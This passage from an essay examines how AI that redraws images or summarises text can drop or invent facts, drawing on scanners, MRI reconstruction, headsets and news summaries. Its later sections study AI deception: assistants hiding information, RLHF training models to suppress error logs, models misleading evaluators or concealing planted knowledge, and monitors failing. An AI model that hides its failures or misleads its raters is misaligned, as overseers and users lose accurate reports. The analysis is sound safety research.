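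Commercial platforms may not be secure enough to enforce these rules. In *When the User Is Inside the User Interface*, Cheng, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) examined apps that include another company's code, such as an advertising library, on five platforms for phones, headsets and web browsers, including those of Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. At least three of their five demonstration attacks worked on every platform. In these attacks, one piece of code interfered with another's virtual objects or with the user's attempts to use them. The researchers reported the problems to the companies, which may have fixed some since. They warn against simply banning the features involved, such as invisible objects, because legitimate apps need them too.

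Web browsers can confine an advertisement to its own frame, but Cheng and colleagues found no equivalent on these platforms. This is a serious problem for any system that exempts safety apps from its covering rules. If an exempt navigation app includes an advertising library, its advertisements may be exempt too, and a faulty or malicious library could make a collision warning disappear. A platform could avoid this by refusing to exempt any app that contains another company's code, or by drawing the few exempt warnings itself.

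## Keeping facts intact when the AI redraws an image or rewrites a text

When a label covers a cyclist, the driver can see that something is blocking the view. Software that redraws the whole picture can remove the cyclist without leaving a sign that anything is missing. A summary can likewise drop a word and still read fluently, with no visible gap. Office scanners altered facts in this way long before headsets could.

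### The scanners that changed numbers

In July 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office machine and found wrong room sizes in the copy. Kriesel (2013) recounts in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that the copy gave one room about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it 14. In an older scan of a cost table, a 65 had become an 85, which stood out only because such tables usually list their figures in ascending order. The false digits were sharp and neatly placed. The machine had produced them by swapping small pieces of the picture, not by misreading text, since text recognition was switched off.

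The machines did this to save space. Their software cut each page into small segments, such as single characters, and grouped the segments that looked alike. It stored one segment from each group and used it in place of the others. If a 6 was grouped with an 8 and the software stored the 8, the copy showed a clean 8 where the 6 had been.

Small type makes such mistakes hard to avoid. At 200 dots per inch, a digit in 7-point type is about 14 pixels high and 10 wide. Suppose a 6 and an 8 differ in 12 of these 140 pixels, and dust and slight misalignment make two prints of the same 6 differ in up to 15. Any tolerance loose enough to group all the 6s together will also include some 8s. A stricter tolerance avoids this but saves less space because it leaves more segments to store.

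Xerox first advised customers to change the compression setting from "normal" to "higher". A notice in the settings menu and two in the 300-page manual had mentioned that characters might change, but the support staff Kriesel spoke to didn't know this. Kriesel then reproduced the error on the "higher" setting. Xerox confirmed that an eight-year-old bug could affect every setting, and began issuing patches for hundreds of thousands of machines. The patches could not repair old scans, and if the paper originals are gone, nobody can tell which numbers are wrong.

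In March 2015, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) prohibited federal agencies from using this kind of pattern matching on scans with legal significance, as Johnson (2015) reports in *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content*. The ban also covers a variant that stores the differences between each segment and its replacement, and so loses no information if it works properly. In a 2017 version of its guideline, BSI explains that even a correct implementation can't provide legal certainty, because nobody can reliably establish that the copy matches the original.

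The same guideline permits other compression methods that discard information. Ordinary lossy compression tends to turn a small digit into a smudge, and a clerk who sees a smudge can go back to the paper. Pattern matching can produce a clean but wrong 8, which gives the clerk no reason to check. *Overview of JBIG*, from JPEG, the standards committee behind the image format Xerox used, praises pattern matching for causing "almost no visible degradation", but that is a drawback for a room size or a dose. A similar rule for mediators would require any loss of information about a protected fact to be recognizable as a loss.

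### The part of an image that measurements leave open

Medical scanners now use software that fills in missing data. An MRI scanner measures an image's spatial frequencies, from coarse shading to fine detail, and software computes the picture from them. Skipping most of the measurements makes a scan four to ten times faster, and a trained neural network supplies what is missing.

Let *x* be the list of true pixel values and *y* = *Ax* the measurements, ignoring noise. The matrix *A* describes what the scanner measures. Any image then splits into two parts:

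*x* = *A*⁺*Ax* + (*I* − *A*⁺*A*)*x*.

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves an image unchanged, and *A*⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which turns measurements back into the smallest image that fits them. The measurements determine the first part. The second part lies in the *null space* of *A*, the set of patterns that the scanner measures as zero, so the data contain no information about it.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels with true values (10, 2), where the 10 is a small bright lesion, and the scanner measures only their sum, 12. The part of the image that this measurement determines is (6, 6), and the null-space part is (4, −4), which adds up to zero.

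Now suppose a network has learned that neighbouring pixels are usually alike, and it proposes (5, 5). The sum is 10, so the proposal disagrees with the data. Software can force agreement by replacing a proposal *x̂* with

*x̂* + *A*⁺(*y* − *Ax̂*),

which spreads the missing 2 evenly and gives (6, 6). The image now fits the measurement perfectly, and the lesion is gone. The image (2, 10), with the lesion in the wrong place, fits just as well. Only another measurement, such as the difference between the pixels, could settle the matter.

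Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, formalised this split between the measured and null-space parts of an image. Software can find and correct errors in the measured part without knowing the true image, but it needs the true image to find errors in the null-space part. Many developers nevertheless cite agreement with the measured data as evidence that an image is faithful. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, point out that this check gives the same result however much the network erases or invents in the null space. The check is also least informative for the fastest scans, because they measure the least.

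The range of possible errors can still be estimated. If pixel values can't be negative, every image from (12, 0) to (0, 12) fits the measurement in the example. Software that answers (6, 6) may be wrong by up to 6 in each pixel, and any other single answer could be wrong by more. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to real scanners by estimating how far apart two realistic images can be and still fit the same data. A method whose images are realistic and fit the data can't add a false detail larger than that distance. But the paper also proves that a method will produce small false details if it fits the data and gives too narrow a range of answers.

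The size limit is the useful result for someone writing an invariant, because estimating it doesn't require the true image. If the limit is larger than a lesion, the system should take more measurements before it shows the area as healthy. But the estimate depends on which images count as realistic, so a collection with no examples of a rare lesion could make the limit too small.

### Lost and invented details in scans

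In *Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?*, Khodakarami, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the individual lesions lost when brain scans were restored. They took detailed scans of 29 people, in which an expert had marked 2,597 lesions, and blurred them to imitate the thick slices that hospitals usually record. They then restored the detail with three methods and ran lesion-finding software on the results. With the best method, the software missed 24% of the lesions it had found in the original scans when the slices were 3 millimetres thick, and 38% when they were 5 millimetres thick. There were few invented lesions.

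Blurring had removed most of these lesions, and the restoration did not recover them. Restored scans still showed more lesions than the thick slices did. But a restored scan looks detailed, so a doctor may take a clear area as evidence of health when the scanner never resolved it. The true losses may be larger than measured, because the software found only 44% of the smallest lesions even in the originals.

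AI does invent details elsewhere. The 2025 DREAM report, *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging*, shows a PET scan in which AI noise removal created false lesions. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial MRI product, in which 84.8% of the accelerated scan sequences contained new artefacts, even though overall image quality was unchanged or better in 95.7%. Some artefacts could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations showed that nothing was there.

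Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool that compares small patches of a reconstructed image with a fully measured reference and flags patches that differ too much at medium levels of detail. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), Kc, Zeng and colleagues applied it to 196 patches from four MRI scans.

| Share of the data used | Reconstruction | Patches flagged |
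|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | Plain calculation | 1.0% |
| Half | Plain calculation | 11.2% |
| A third | Plain calculation | 30.6% |
| A third | Neural network | 21.9% |
| A third | Hand-designed smoothing | 21.4% |

The network made fewer errors than the plain calculation with the same data, but many more than a full scan. Its images also looked better than the plain calculation's, so viewers had less warning of the remaining errors. The error rates depend on a threshold the researchers tuned and come from only four scans, so the ranking matters more than the exact figures.

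In a separate test on CT scans, the tool flagged 3.7% of patches when a network processed images like those it had trained on, and 6.5% when the images were sharper. A second network scored higher on standard measures of image quality, yet the tool flagged more of its patches. Kc and colleagues could not tell whether the second network invented more content or the tool wrongly flagged more of its patches.

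Standard quality scores are poor at detecting such losses because they average over the whole image. The most common one, the peak signal-to-noise ratio or PSNR, is based on the mean squared error of all pixels. If a lesion fills a fraction *f* of the brain, and the squared error there is *r* times the error elsewhere, Mai and colleagues show that the score changes by

10 log₁₀(1 + *f*(*r* − 1)) decibels.

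A stroke lesion of 100 cubic millimetres, about 6 millimetres across, fills roughly 1/14,000 of a 1.4-litre brain. Even if the error there is 100 times larger than elsewhere, erasing the lesion changes the PSNR by only 0.03 decibels. Developers usually report PSNR to two decimal places, so the loss would barely change the reported figure. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) confirms the problem in experiments where reliable and hallucinated images overlapped almost completely on three standard scores.

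It is better to test whether doctors find the disease, but few developers do. Of the 263 studies that Mai and colleagues reviewed, only 18 recorded both a quality score and a reader's assessment for the same images. Some tests with readers have had encouraging results. In *Deep learning-based image enhancement for improved black blood imaging in brain metastasis*, two readers found an average of 86% of 281 brain tumours on AI-enhanced images, compared with 79% on standard ones. For tumours under 5 millimetres, the figures were 78% and 69%. A ban on all learned reconstruction would therefore leave some patients undiagnosed.

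Reader studies also need a baseline for how consistently readers repeat their own findings. *An AI-Based Solution for Denoising Fast-Acquisition [18F]FDG PET* compared standard PET scans with much shorter ones that AI had cleaned up. On the shorter scans, readers found 70% and 68% of the lesions they had reported on the standard scans. But when they reread the standard scans, they found only 80% of those lesions, so most of the apparent loss may come from the readers' own inconsistency.

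We can't expect readers to spot generated images by eye. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two experienced neuroradiologists labeled about 19% of synthetic MRI images and about 17% of real ones as synthetic.

### Headsets that redraw the camera view

In daylight, a camera headset has less to fill in than a fast MRI scanner, because its cameras measure most of what it shows. The cameras miss detail in the dark and at a distance. They also miss some areas behind nearby objects that the eyes would see, because they sit in front of the eyes and view the scene from a slightly different place. Software that brightens, sharpens or fills in these areas has to supply some of the content itself.

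Suppose a driver sees the road through a headset whose camera view has 18 pixels per degree, about what Meta gives for the Quest 3. Digits 30 centimetres high on a road sign 100 metres away span 0.17 degrees, or three pixels, so the camera can hardly distinguish a speed limit of 30 from one of 80. Sharpening software trained on road signs may still guess the number and draw it crisply. At 40 metres the digits are nearly eight pixels high and the software may correct the number, but the driver may already have acted on the wrong limit. A headset that followed BSI's logic would leave the number blurred until the camera could resolve it.

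If networks make more errors on unfamiliar images, as the CT result suggests, a headset that redraws a street may make the most errors on people who look least like those in its training data, such as the rider of a cargo tricycle or someone crawling after a fall.

Removing single objects is already fast enough for a headset, and redrawing the whole view is getting close. In July 2025, Decart released MirageLSD, which redraws live video to match a text prompt in under 40 milliseconds per frame. Headsets such as the Vision Pro and Quest 3 mostly just correct and warp their camera video, and at 90 frames per second they have only 11 milliseconds for each frame. Redrawing the whole view in a comfortable headset therefore still requires faster hardware or smaller models, but redrawing a few areas of each frame is within reach.

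Headset wearers also lack the safeguards of radiologists, who can compare several images of the same brain and order another scan. Someone crossing a road has only one view and a few seconds. The nearest substitute is a second sensor, such as a depth camera, which can detect a solid object where the redrawn picture shows empty road. This works only if the sensor's data bypass the model that drew the picture.

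### Summaries that changed the news

Rewritten text can also contain errors that look as clean as the false 8. In December 2024, the BBC complained to Apple about the AI summaries that iPhones displayed in place of news notifications. One summary, under the BBC's name, falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Another turned a *New York Times* notification about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested". In January 2025, a third announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before he played the final, which he went on to win.

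Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps that month and put its other notification summaries in italics. It brought the news summaries back with iOS 26 in September 2025. Users now choose whether to receive them, and a notice warns that summarising may change a headline's meaning. The warning is accurate, but it applies equally to every summary, so it doesn't help users identify false ones.

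In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a much larger study of AI assistants. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

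The broadcasters collected these answers in mid-2025 from free versions of the assistants, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. The assessors worked for the organisations whose reporting could be misrepresented, which may have made them strict. The assistants also had to find the news as well as condense it, whereas a mediator that summarises forty messages already has the full text. It should therefore invent less, but it has just as many opportunities to leave something out.

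In an earlier BBC study, from February 2025, 13% of the quotations that assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article. Software can catch these errors almost perfectly by searching the article for the quoted words.

### Checks on names, numbers, negations and warnings

The same idea extends to other protected items. Let *K*(*t*) be the set of names, numbers, negations and warnings in a text *t*. One condition forbids additions:

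*K*(summary) ⊆ *K*(source).

A second condition forbids omissions:

*K*(source) ⊆ *K*(summary).

Requiring every name and number in a summary to appear in the source is practical for almost any summary, and would catch an 85 that was a 65 in the source. But an empty summary would also pass. Requiring the summary to include every name and number from the source prevents that, but forty messages may contain a hundred of them, too many for a two-line summary. A designer has to reserve this second requirement for a short list of facts, such as warnings and deadlines.

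The two conditions together still let serious errors through, as these examples show. The first is adapted from Apple's case, and the others are invented.

| Source | Summary | Why a simple check passes it |
|---|---|---|
| A court has issued an arrest warrant for Netanyahu | Netanyahu arrested | The name is correct, and the error is in the verb |
| Adults 5 mg, children 2 mg | Adults 2 mg, children 5 mg | Every name and number is present, in the wrong pairs |
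| The bridge is safe only for pedestrians | The bridge is safe | The lost condition is not a name, number or negation |
| 39 messages about a party, and "I can smell gas on the stairs" | Neighbours are planning a party | The message doesn't contain the word "warning" |

The false summaries about Mangione and Littler would also have passed a check on names, because both men were in the news. Checking pairs or triples, such as "adults, dose, 5 mg", catches the swapped doses. A second language model can check whether the source supports each statement in a summary, which should catch the false arrest. To catch a summary that leaves out the gas leak, the checker has to judge which facts in the source the recipient needs to know and check that the summary includes them.

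Negations are hard to check because software that counts the word "not" raises false alarms. It would flag a change from "The bridge is not safe" to "The bridge is unsafe", although the two sentences mean the same thing. A checker that compares meanings handles this better but sometimes makes errors of its own. If it is a copy of the model that wrote the summary, it may well misread the source in the same way.

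The safest way for the mediator to handle a warning, such as an official alert, is to leave it out of the summary and display it word for word. The mediator has to quote the whole message, or at least the whole sentence, because an exact excerpt can still change the meaning. For example, quoting only "Drink the water" from "Drink the water only after boiling it" omits the instruction to boil it first. For everything else, the mediator can state how many messages it condensed and link to them.

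### Copying protected regions from the camera

A camera headset can treat parts of a picture the same way. Let *c* be the camera image, *g* the image that the model generates, and *m* a mask that is 1 in protected regions and 0 elsewhere. The headset displays

*v* = *mc* + (1 − *m*)*g*,

calculated separately for each pixel. Inside the mask, the displayed image has to equal the camera image, and software can verify that on every frame by subtracting one from the other. It needs no judgement about meaning and takes very little time. On a real headset, the comparison has to come after the correction for the position of the eyes, and that correction should be a fixed geometric calculation that the model can't influence.

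The method has several weaknesses. The mask usually depends on a recogniser, so the model can still redraw a cyclist whom the recogniser misses. Changes outside the mask can also mislead the viewer. If the model shifts a lane marking, a faithfully copied cyclist appears to be in the wrong lane, and the model can also draw a second, imaginary cyclist. At night, the copied region may be dark and grainy in the middle of a bright, clean street, which makes the cyclist harder to see than if software had brightened the whole picture evenly.

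Brightening by a fixed formula solves part of the last problem. If the software applies the same brightness curve to every pixel in the region, light areas stay lighter than dark ones and no new shapes appear. The picture stays grainy, so viewers can tell that the camera captured little light.

Reversing the default deals with many of the recogniser's misses. The headset copies the camera image everywhere and lets the model redraw only regions that it has positively identified as safe to change, such as an advertisement or the clutter on a desk. A cyclist whom no recogniser detects then stays in view. The system would remove the cyclist only if it mistook them for something safe to change, which should happen far less often than a simple miss. But users get less of what they asked for, because the model can't restyle a whole street. That is a reasonable tradeoff for someone walking in traffic,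 though a headset could allow much more redrawing for someone sitting at home.

A fast MRI scan has no original picture to copy from, because software has to compute the image from the measured data. The closest equivalent to copying is to show doctors a plain reconstruction from that data beside the network's version. The plain reconstruction would look worse, but a lesion visible in only one of them would be a reason to scan again.

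### Provenance records and Article 50

Provenance records document where content came from. C2PA, the main industry standard, attaches a signed list to a file that names the device or program that made the file and the edits made since. A cryptographic fingerprint reveals any change made after signing. The record identifies who vouches for a picture, but it can't show that the picture is true. For example, a Xerox scanner with a signing key would have signed the false 85 along with the rest of the page.

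Devices can also sign things they shouldn't. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a user got a Z6III camera to sign an image that had not come from its own sensor.

For a live view, signatures are mainly useful to investigators, who could compare raw and displayed video after an accident and know that nobody had edited either recording. Signatures don't help a wearer who is crossing the road. The stored video also shows bystanders, so the headset should keep only short samples and delete them after a fixed time.

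Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, adds a duty to label. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a form that machines can detect, although amendments gave providers of systems already on the market a few extra months to comply. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it. Those that publish AI-written text to inform the public must also disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

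These duties concern whether AI made or altered something, but a viewer usually needs to know which facts changed. A headset that redraws every frame could mark every frame, and the wearer still wouldn't know that a cyclist was missing from the image. A reader may never see the machine-readable mark on a notification summary. People who use AI for private purposes have no duty to disclose deepfakes, so someone who sets a headset to restyle their own walk to work doesn't have to label what they see.

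Article 50 also exempts systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. Noise removal, sharpening and compression, the processes that changed room sizes and lost lesions, all sound like standard editing. The reference to meaning could still be useful, because altering a few pixels can change the meaning, as when 65 becomes 85. A manufacturer that relies on this part of the exemption is claiming that its software preserves meaning, and a regulator could ask for error rates that support the claim, measured separately for numbers, signs and people.

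## When an AI has reason to hide things from the person it serves

A mediator can also hide a fact because hiding it scores better than showing it. The score may measure what the driver wants, such as a quick and safe arrival, or only something that usually goes with it, such as a five-star rating after the trip. An AI that searches for the highest score can hide facts in ways no programmer thought of, even when the score measures exactly what the driver wants.

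### A person and an assistant with the same goal

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who receive the same reward, although only the person knows what the reward depends on. A driver might care more about cheap parking than a short walk, and the assistant has to infer this from what the driver does. In the partially observable version, each also sees only part of the world. The assistant may have data on which car parks are full, while the driver can see that a street is blocked. A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do based on everything one has observed, and a solution is a pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, that together earn the highest expected reward.

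Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) model an assistant that has no interests of its own. They prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that it may still have to hide things from the person it serves, for that person's benefit.

Their definition of hiding compares actions. Let *O*(*o* | *s*, *a*) be the probability that the person observes *o* when the world is in state *s* and the assistant takes action *a*. An action *â* *interferes with observation* if another available action *a* has the same effect on the world and earns the same immediate reward, but gives the person strictly more information. Action *a* gives at least as much information if some random procedure *F* satisfies

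*O*(*o* | *s*, *â*) = Σ *F*(*o* | *o*′) *O*(*o*′ | *s*, *a*) for every *s*,

where the sum runs over all observations *o*′. It gives strictly more if no procedure works in the other direction. For example, anyone can blur a sharp photograph without looking at the scene, but nobody can recover the sharp photograph from the blurred one.

This standard requires more than preserving what the person would see without the display. If a car detects a cyclist behind the roof pillar and could outline them but doesn't, that counts as interference, even though the driver wouldn't see the cyclist with the display off either. The definition also doesn't account for clutter. A display with sixty labels counts as more informative than one with only ten of them, because an ideal reader could disregard the other fifty.

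Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can allow for what it hides. Such a person is less certain than they could be, but their beliefs are still well calibrated. Few users of a real mediator know its policy, so most don't have this protection.

### Hiding things to pass on information

In one of their examples, a person wants to install a program and asks for a list of versions. The assistant knows which versions will work with the person's other software, but it can communicate only by removing entries from the list. The reward is 1 for installing a version that works and 0 otherwise. Suppose six versions are available and two work. With the full list, the person has to guess and earns 2/6 ≈ 0.33 on average. If the assistant removes the four that don't work, the person earns 1.

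Every optimal pair of policies in this game requires interference. The person behaves sensibly, taking the list at face value and picking something on it. The shortened list carries information that the full one lacks, so this is consistent with the classic result that free information never makes a lone decision-maker worse off.

Emmons and colleagues resolve the puzzle by also comparing whole policies. A person who sees a shortened list without knowing why it is short loses information, but one who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns which ones work. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference when whole policies are compared. This gives theoretical support to the notice on a ship's chart that some categories are hidden. Similarly, if a display shows only car parks with free spaces, a driver who doesn't know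 this may be misled into thinking the list is complete.

The assistant no longer needs to interfere through individual actions if either of two conditions holds. The first is that it has no private information, meaning that the person's observations determine everything the assistant observes. The second is that it can send the person messages without any limit or drawback. Emmons and colleagues doubt that real messages meet the second condition, because messages take time to read, and people and AI systems sometimes misunderstand each other. A driver three seconds from a cyclist can't read an explanation. But a mediator often has easy ways to communicate, such as greying out the full car parks instead of deleting them.

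### Hiding things to learn what the person wants

The assistant may also interfere to learn the person's preferences. In another example, a person chooses between two computers for a job, and the assistant later chooses one for a more important job. The person has a strong preference between graphics processors and ordinary ones, and a slight preference between brands of ordinary processor, but the assistant knows neither preference.

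Suppose both computers on offer have ordinary processors but are different brands. If the assistant shows this truthfully, the person picks the preferred brand and earns 1. The assistant learns nothing about the person's preference on graphics processors, so it has to guess on the later job, which is worth 10 if it guesses right. If both preferences are equally likely, the expected total is 1 + 5 = 6. The assistant could instead make one of the computers look as if it had graphics processors. It would then learn that preference from the person's choice, but the person would have only a one-in-two chance of getting the preferred brand, so the expected total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

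This incentive goes away if the person plays optimally by using the choice between two ordinary computers as a code for the other preference, but Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible. It also goes away if both sides can send each other messages, because the person can then state the preference. A one-way channel from the assistant to the person does not remove it.

This case is more worrying for a mediator because the assistant displays something false. A headset doing the same would show a café that isn't there to find out whether the wearer likes coffee. An invariant against altering facts forbids this, and the designer loses little by asking the wearer instead.

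### Hiding things from people who make mistakes

A further incentive arises when people make errors, even if neither side has private information. Emmons and colleagues use the *Boltzmann* model, in which people choose better options more often but not always. If one option is worth *Δ* more than the other, the chance of choosing it is

1 / (1 + e^(−*βΔ*)),

where a higher *β* means fewer errors. People in this model choose carefully when much is at stake and almost at random when little is.

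Suppose that a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual page says which setting is better and by how much. A summary says only which is better, so the person expects it to be worth 4. With *β* = 1, the average rewards are

- full page: ½ × 7/(1 + e⁻⁷) + ½ × 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 3.862
- summary: 4/(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 3.928.

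The summary does better because it keeps the person careful when only 1 is at stake. Emmons and colleagues add that a long page is easier to misread, which is plausible, but the formula does not depend on length.

They prove that such a game exists for every *β* above zero. In a given game, however, the advantage depends on how often the person errs. The same formulas give these results for other values of *β*:

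| *β* | Chance of choosing the better setting when it is worth 4 more | Average reward with the full page | Average reward with the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.25 | 73% | 3.26 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 98% | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | Almost 100% | 3.98 | 4.00 |

People who make the most errors are better off with the full page, because learning that 7 is at stake makes them more careful. In this example, the summary gains at most about 0.09 and can lose about 0.34, so an assistant that is unsure how error-prone someone is should lean towards showing the full page. But the Boltzmann model leaves out the evidence on clutter and attention, which gives stronger reasons for a short display.

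### How much to hide in a simulated choice

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice between five products. Each product has two scores, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees the first score of every product the assistant leaves visible, and the assistant knows some or all of the second scores. It hides a fixed number of products, starting with those it expects to have the lowest second score. Hiding a product conveys some of what the assistant knows, but also withholds a first score the person could have used.

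Over 30,000 simulated games per setting, the assistant gained nothing from hiding products when it had no private information, and its gain grew with the amount of private information it had. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, effectively making the choice for the person.

If the person always picks the highest visible first score, the averages can be calculated exactly.

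| Products hidden | Assistant knows no second scores | Assistant knows all five second scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

In this model, the AI hides things as a substitute for giving the person information. Telling the person all five second scores would raise the average to 1.48, higher than any amount of hiding could.

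No real mediator will be optimal, because the computation needed to solve such games can grow exponentially with their size. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient methods for a simpler repeated game, in which the assistant responds only to the person's actions. That assistant has no private information to pass on, so the methods don't yet cover a car that has detected something the driver can't see.

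### A ban, permission or a short list

A ban on all interference would make assistants less helpful. In the product game, it would cut the average from 1.42 to 1.33 when the assistant couldn't tell the person what it knew. On a windscreen it could do far more damage, because it would mean never removing anything, which hides the cyclist among labels. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their definition can count leaving out something the person already knows as interference.

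Permission has a different drawback, because the theorems assume the assistant shares the person's goals exactly. If a display left out a car park, the driver would see the same screen whether the car park was full or a competitor had paid for the omission.

If hiding a fact for a good reason brings a benefit *B* and hiding it for a bad reason does harm *H*, permission is better than a ban only when the share of omissions with good reasons is above *H* / (*H* + *B*). This threshold is like the one for hiding a label in front of a possible cyclist.

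Wrongly hiding a car park may do about as much harm as rightly hiding one does good, so letting an AI hide car parks is worthwhile if it has good reasons for most of these omissions. If wrongly hiding a cyclist does 1,000 times as much harm as rightly hiding one does good, the AI would need good reasons for over 99.9% of omissions, and no one has enough evidence about an AI's goals to be that confident in it.

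A short list of protected facts is therefore a reasonable compromise. It bans interference where trust would have to be almost perfect and permits it elsewhere. The ban should also sacrifice little benefit. An assistant that knows something about a cyclist that the driver doesn't can convey it with a thin outline or a sound, and it can ask about preferences when the car is parked. The summary's advantage also came from cases where little was at stake, unlike a collision.

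The list of protected facts doesn't stop an assistant from misleading people about everything else, such as where to park. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could reveal when they interfere with what users see and let users override the interference. These measures suit unlisted facts well, since a driver who suspects that the assistant has left out some car parks has time to ask for all of them.

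### Ratings from people who see only part of the outcome

An assistant that shares the person's goal has reason to reveal its failures. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant tries to install a program on a remote machine where logging is switched off, and succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, worth 1 if the program works and −2 if it doesn't, or do nothing. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only when the installation worked and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant switches logging on.

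Training on ratings can produce the opposite behaviour. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare samples of an AI's behaviour, software learns a reward function from their choices, and training adjusts the AI to maximise that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the raters see only part of the outcome.

In the main example, an AI has installed one package, worth 1 to the user, and tries to install a second, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The AI can log any error or use a command that suppresses error messages. Hiding a failure subtracts 1 more. Suppose that the second installation works half the time. A rater who sees a log with no mention of the second package thinks it equally likely that the AI never tried to install it, for a total of 1, or that it hid a failure, for a total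 of −5. The rater therefore scores the hidden failure at −2, the average of the two.

| Policy | Total if the installation works | True total if it fails | Apparent total if it fails | True average | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log errors | 11 | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hide errors | 11 | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF maximises the last column, so it trains the AI to hide errors, although this leaves the user worse off. The AI learns to log errors only if raters suspect a hidden failure with a probability above 5/(5 + *r*), where *r* is the additional harm of hiding a failure. With *r* = 1, this threshold is about 83%.

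Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, when the AI earns a better score by making people overestimate it more. They also describe *overjustification*, when it gives up real value to keep people from underestimating it. In a second example, the AI produces long logs that the user doesn't want, to prove that it did the work. Similarly, a windscreen display trained on ratings might clutter the view by outlining every pedestrian on a distant pavement to show that it is working.

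Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur when three conditions hold. First, what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world, with no randomness. Second, raters choose in the Boltzmann pattern, based on what they believe happened. Third, neither the policy that RLHF prefers nor the truly best policy is optimal by the other's standard. The problem would vanish if raters knew the AI's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues regard this as unrealistic.

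A mediator is especially prone to this problem because it produces the view that its users rate. If it hid a cyclist from a driver and the cyclist swerved out of the way, the driver would remember a calm trip with an uncluttered display and wouldn't know to lower the rating.

Developers can try to correct for what raters don't see. Lang and colleagues built this correction into the learning process and found the best policy in three of four simple tests where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the AI still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, so developers can't tell from the ratings which the user prefers. The correction also requires knowing what raters believe. A related weakness is that people rate advice before they know how following it will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) addresses this by simulating hindsight.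 Hindsight would help a driver whom the display sent to a full car park, but not one who never learns about the cyclist.

It is safer not to use users' ratings to train how the AI presents protected facts. A manufacturer could use ratings to train the display's style, and test how it shows cyclists against recorded scenes in which their positions are known.

### Cases in language models

In experiments, language models have learned to mislead their evaluators. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a model that altered a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that a checklist appeared complete. It also describes an experiment in which models misled people with little time or expertise into overrating their answers and programs. Those people resemble a mediator's users more closely than the simulated evaluator does, because the users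 are also busy and rarely check what they are shown.

The ratings may be less reliable than they look. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked people which of two texts they preferred, then secretly swapped some of their choices. People missed 91% of the swaps. Fifteen language models serving as judges detected nearly all of them while their earlier reasoning was still visible, but missed over half once it was removed. Wu also corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but barely changed the standard accuracy measure, so a developer who watched only that measure would see no problem.

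*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) shows that a direct question may not reveal what knowledge a model is using. The researchers trained one model to reply as if the user were female while denying that it knew the user's gender. The most effective way to expose the secret was to write the beginning of an answer and have the model complete it. An inspector could try this on a mediator that summarises messages, for instance by having it complete the sentence "The message I left out was". However, the researchers planted these secrets, and a model that had learned to hide something during ordinary training might respond differently.

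*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) notes that evaluators see a smaller share of what AI agents do as tasks become more complex. It warns that a fixed monitor remains vulnerable to more sophisticated deception, and that training models to confess works only if the models recognise their own faults. It treats the agent and the monitor as players in a game.

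### The guarded vault

In the cases so far, a log or camera could have shown the person what they were missing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers an AI that can make the camera itself misleading.

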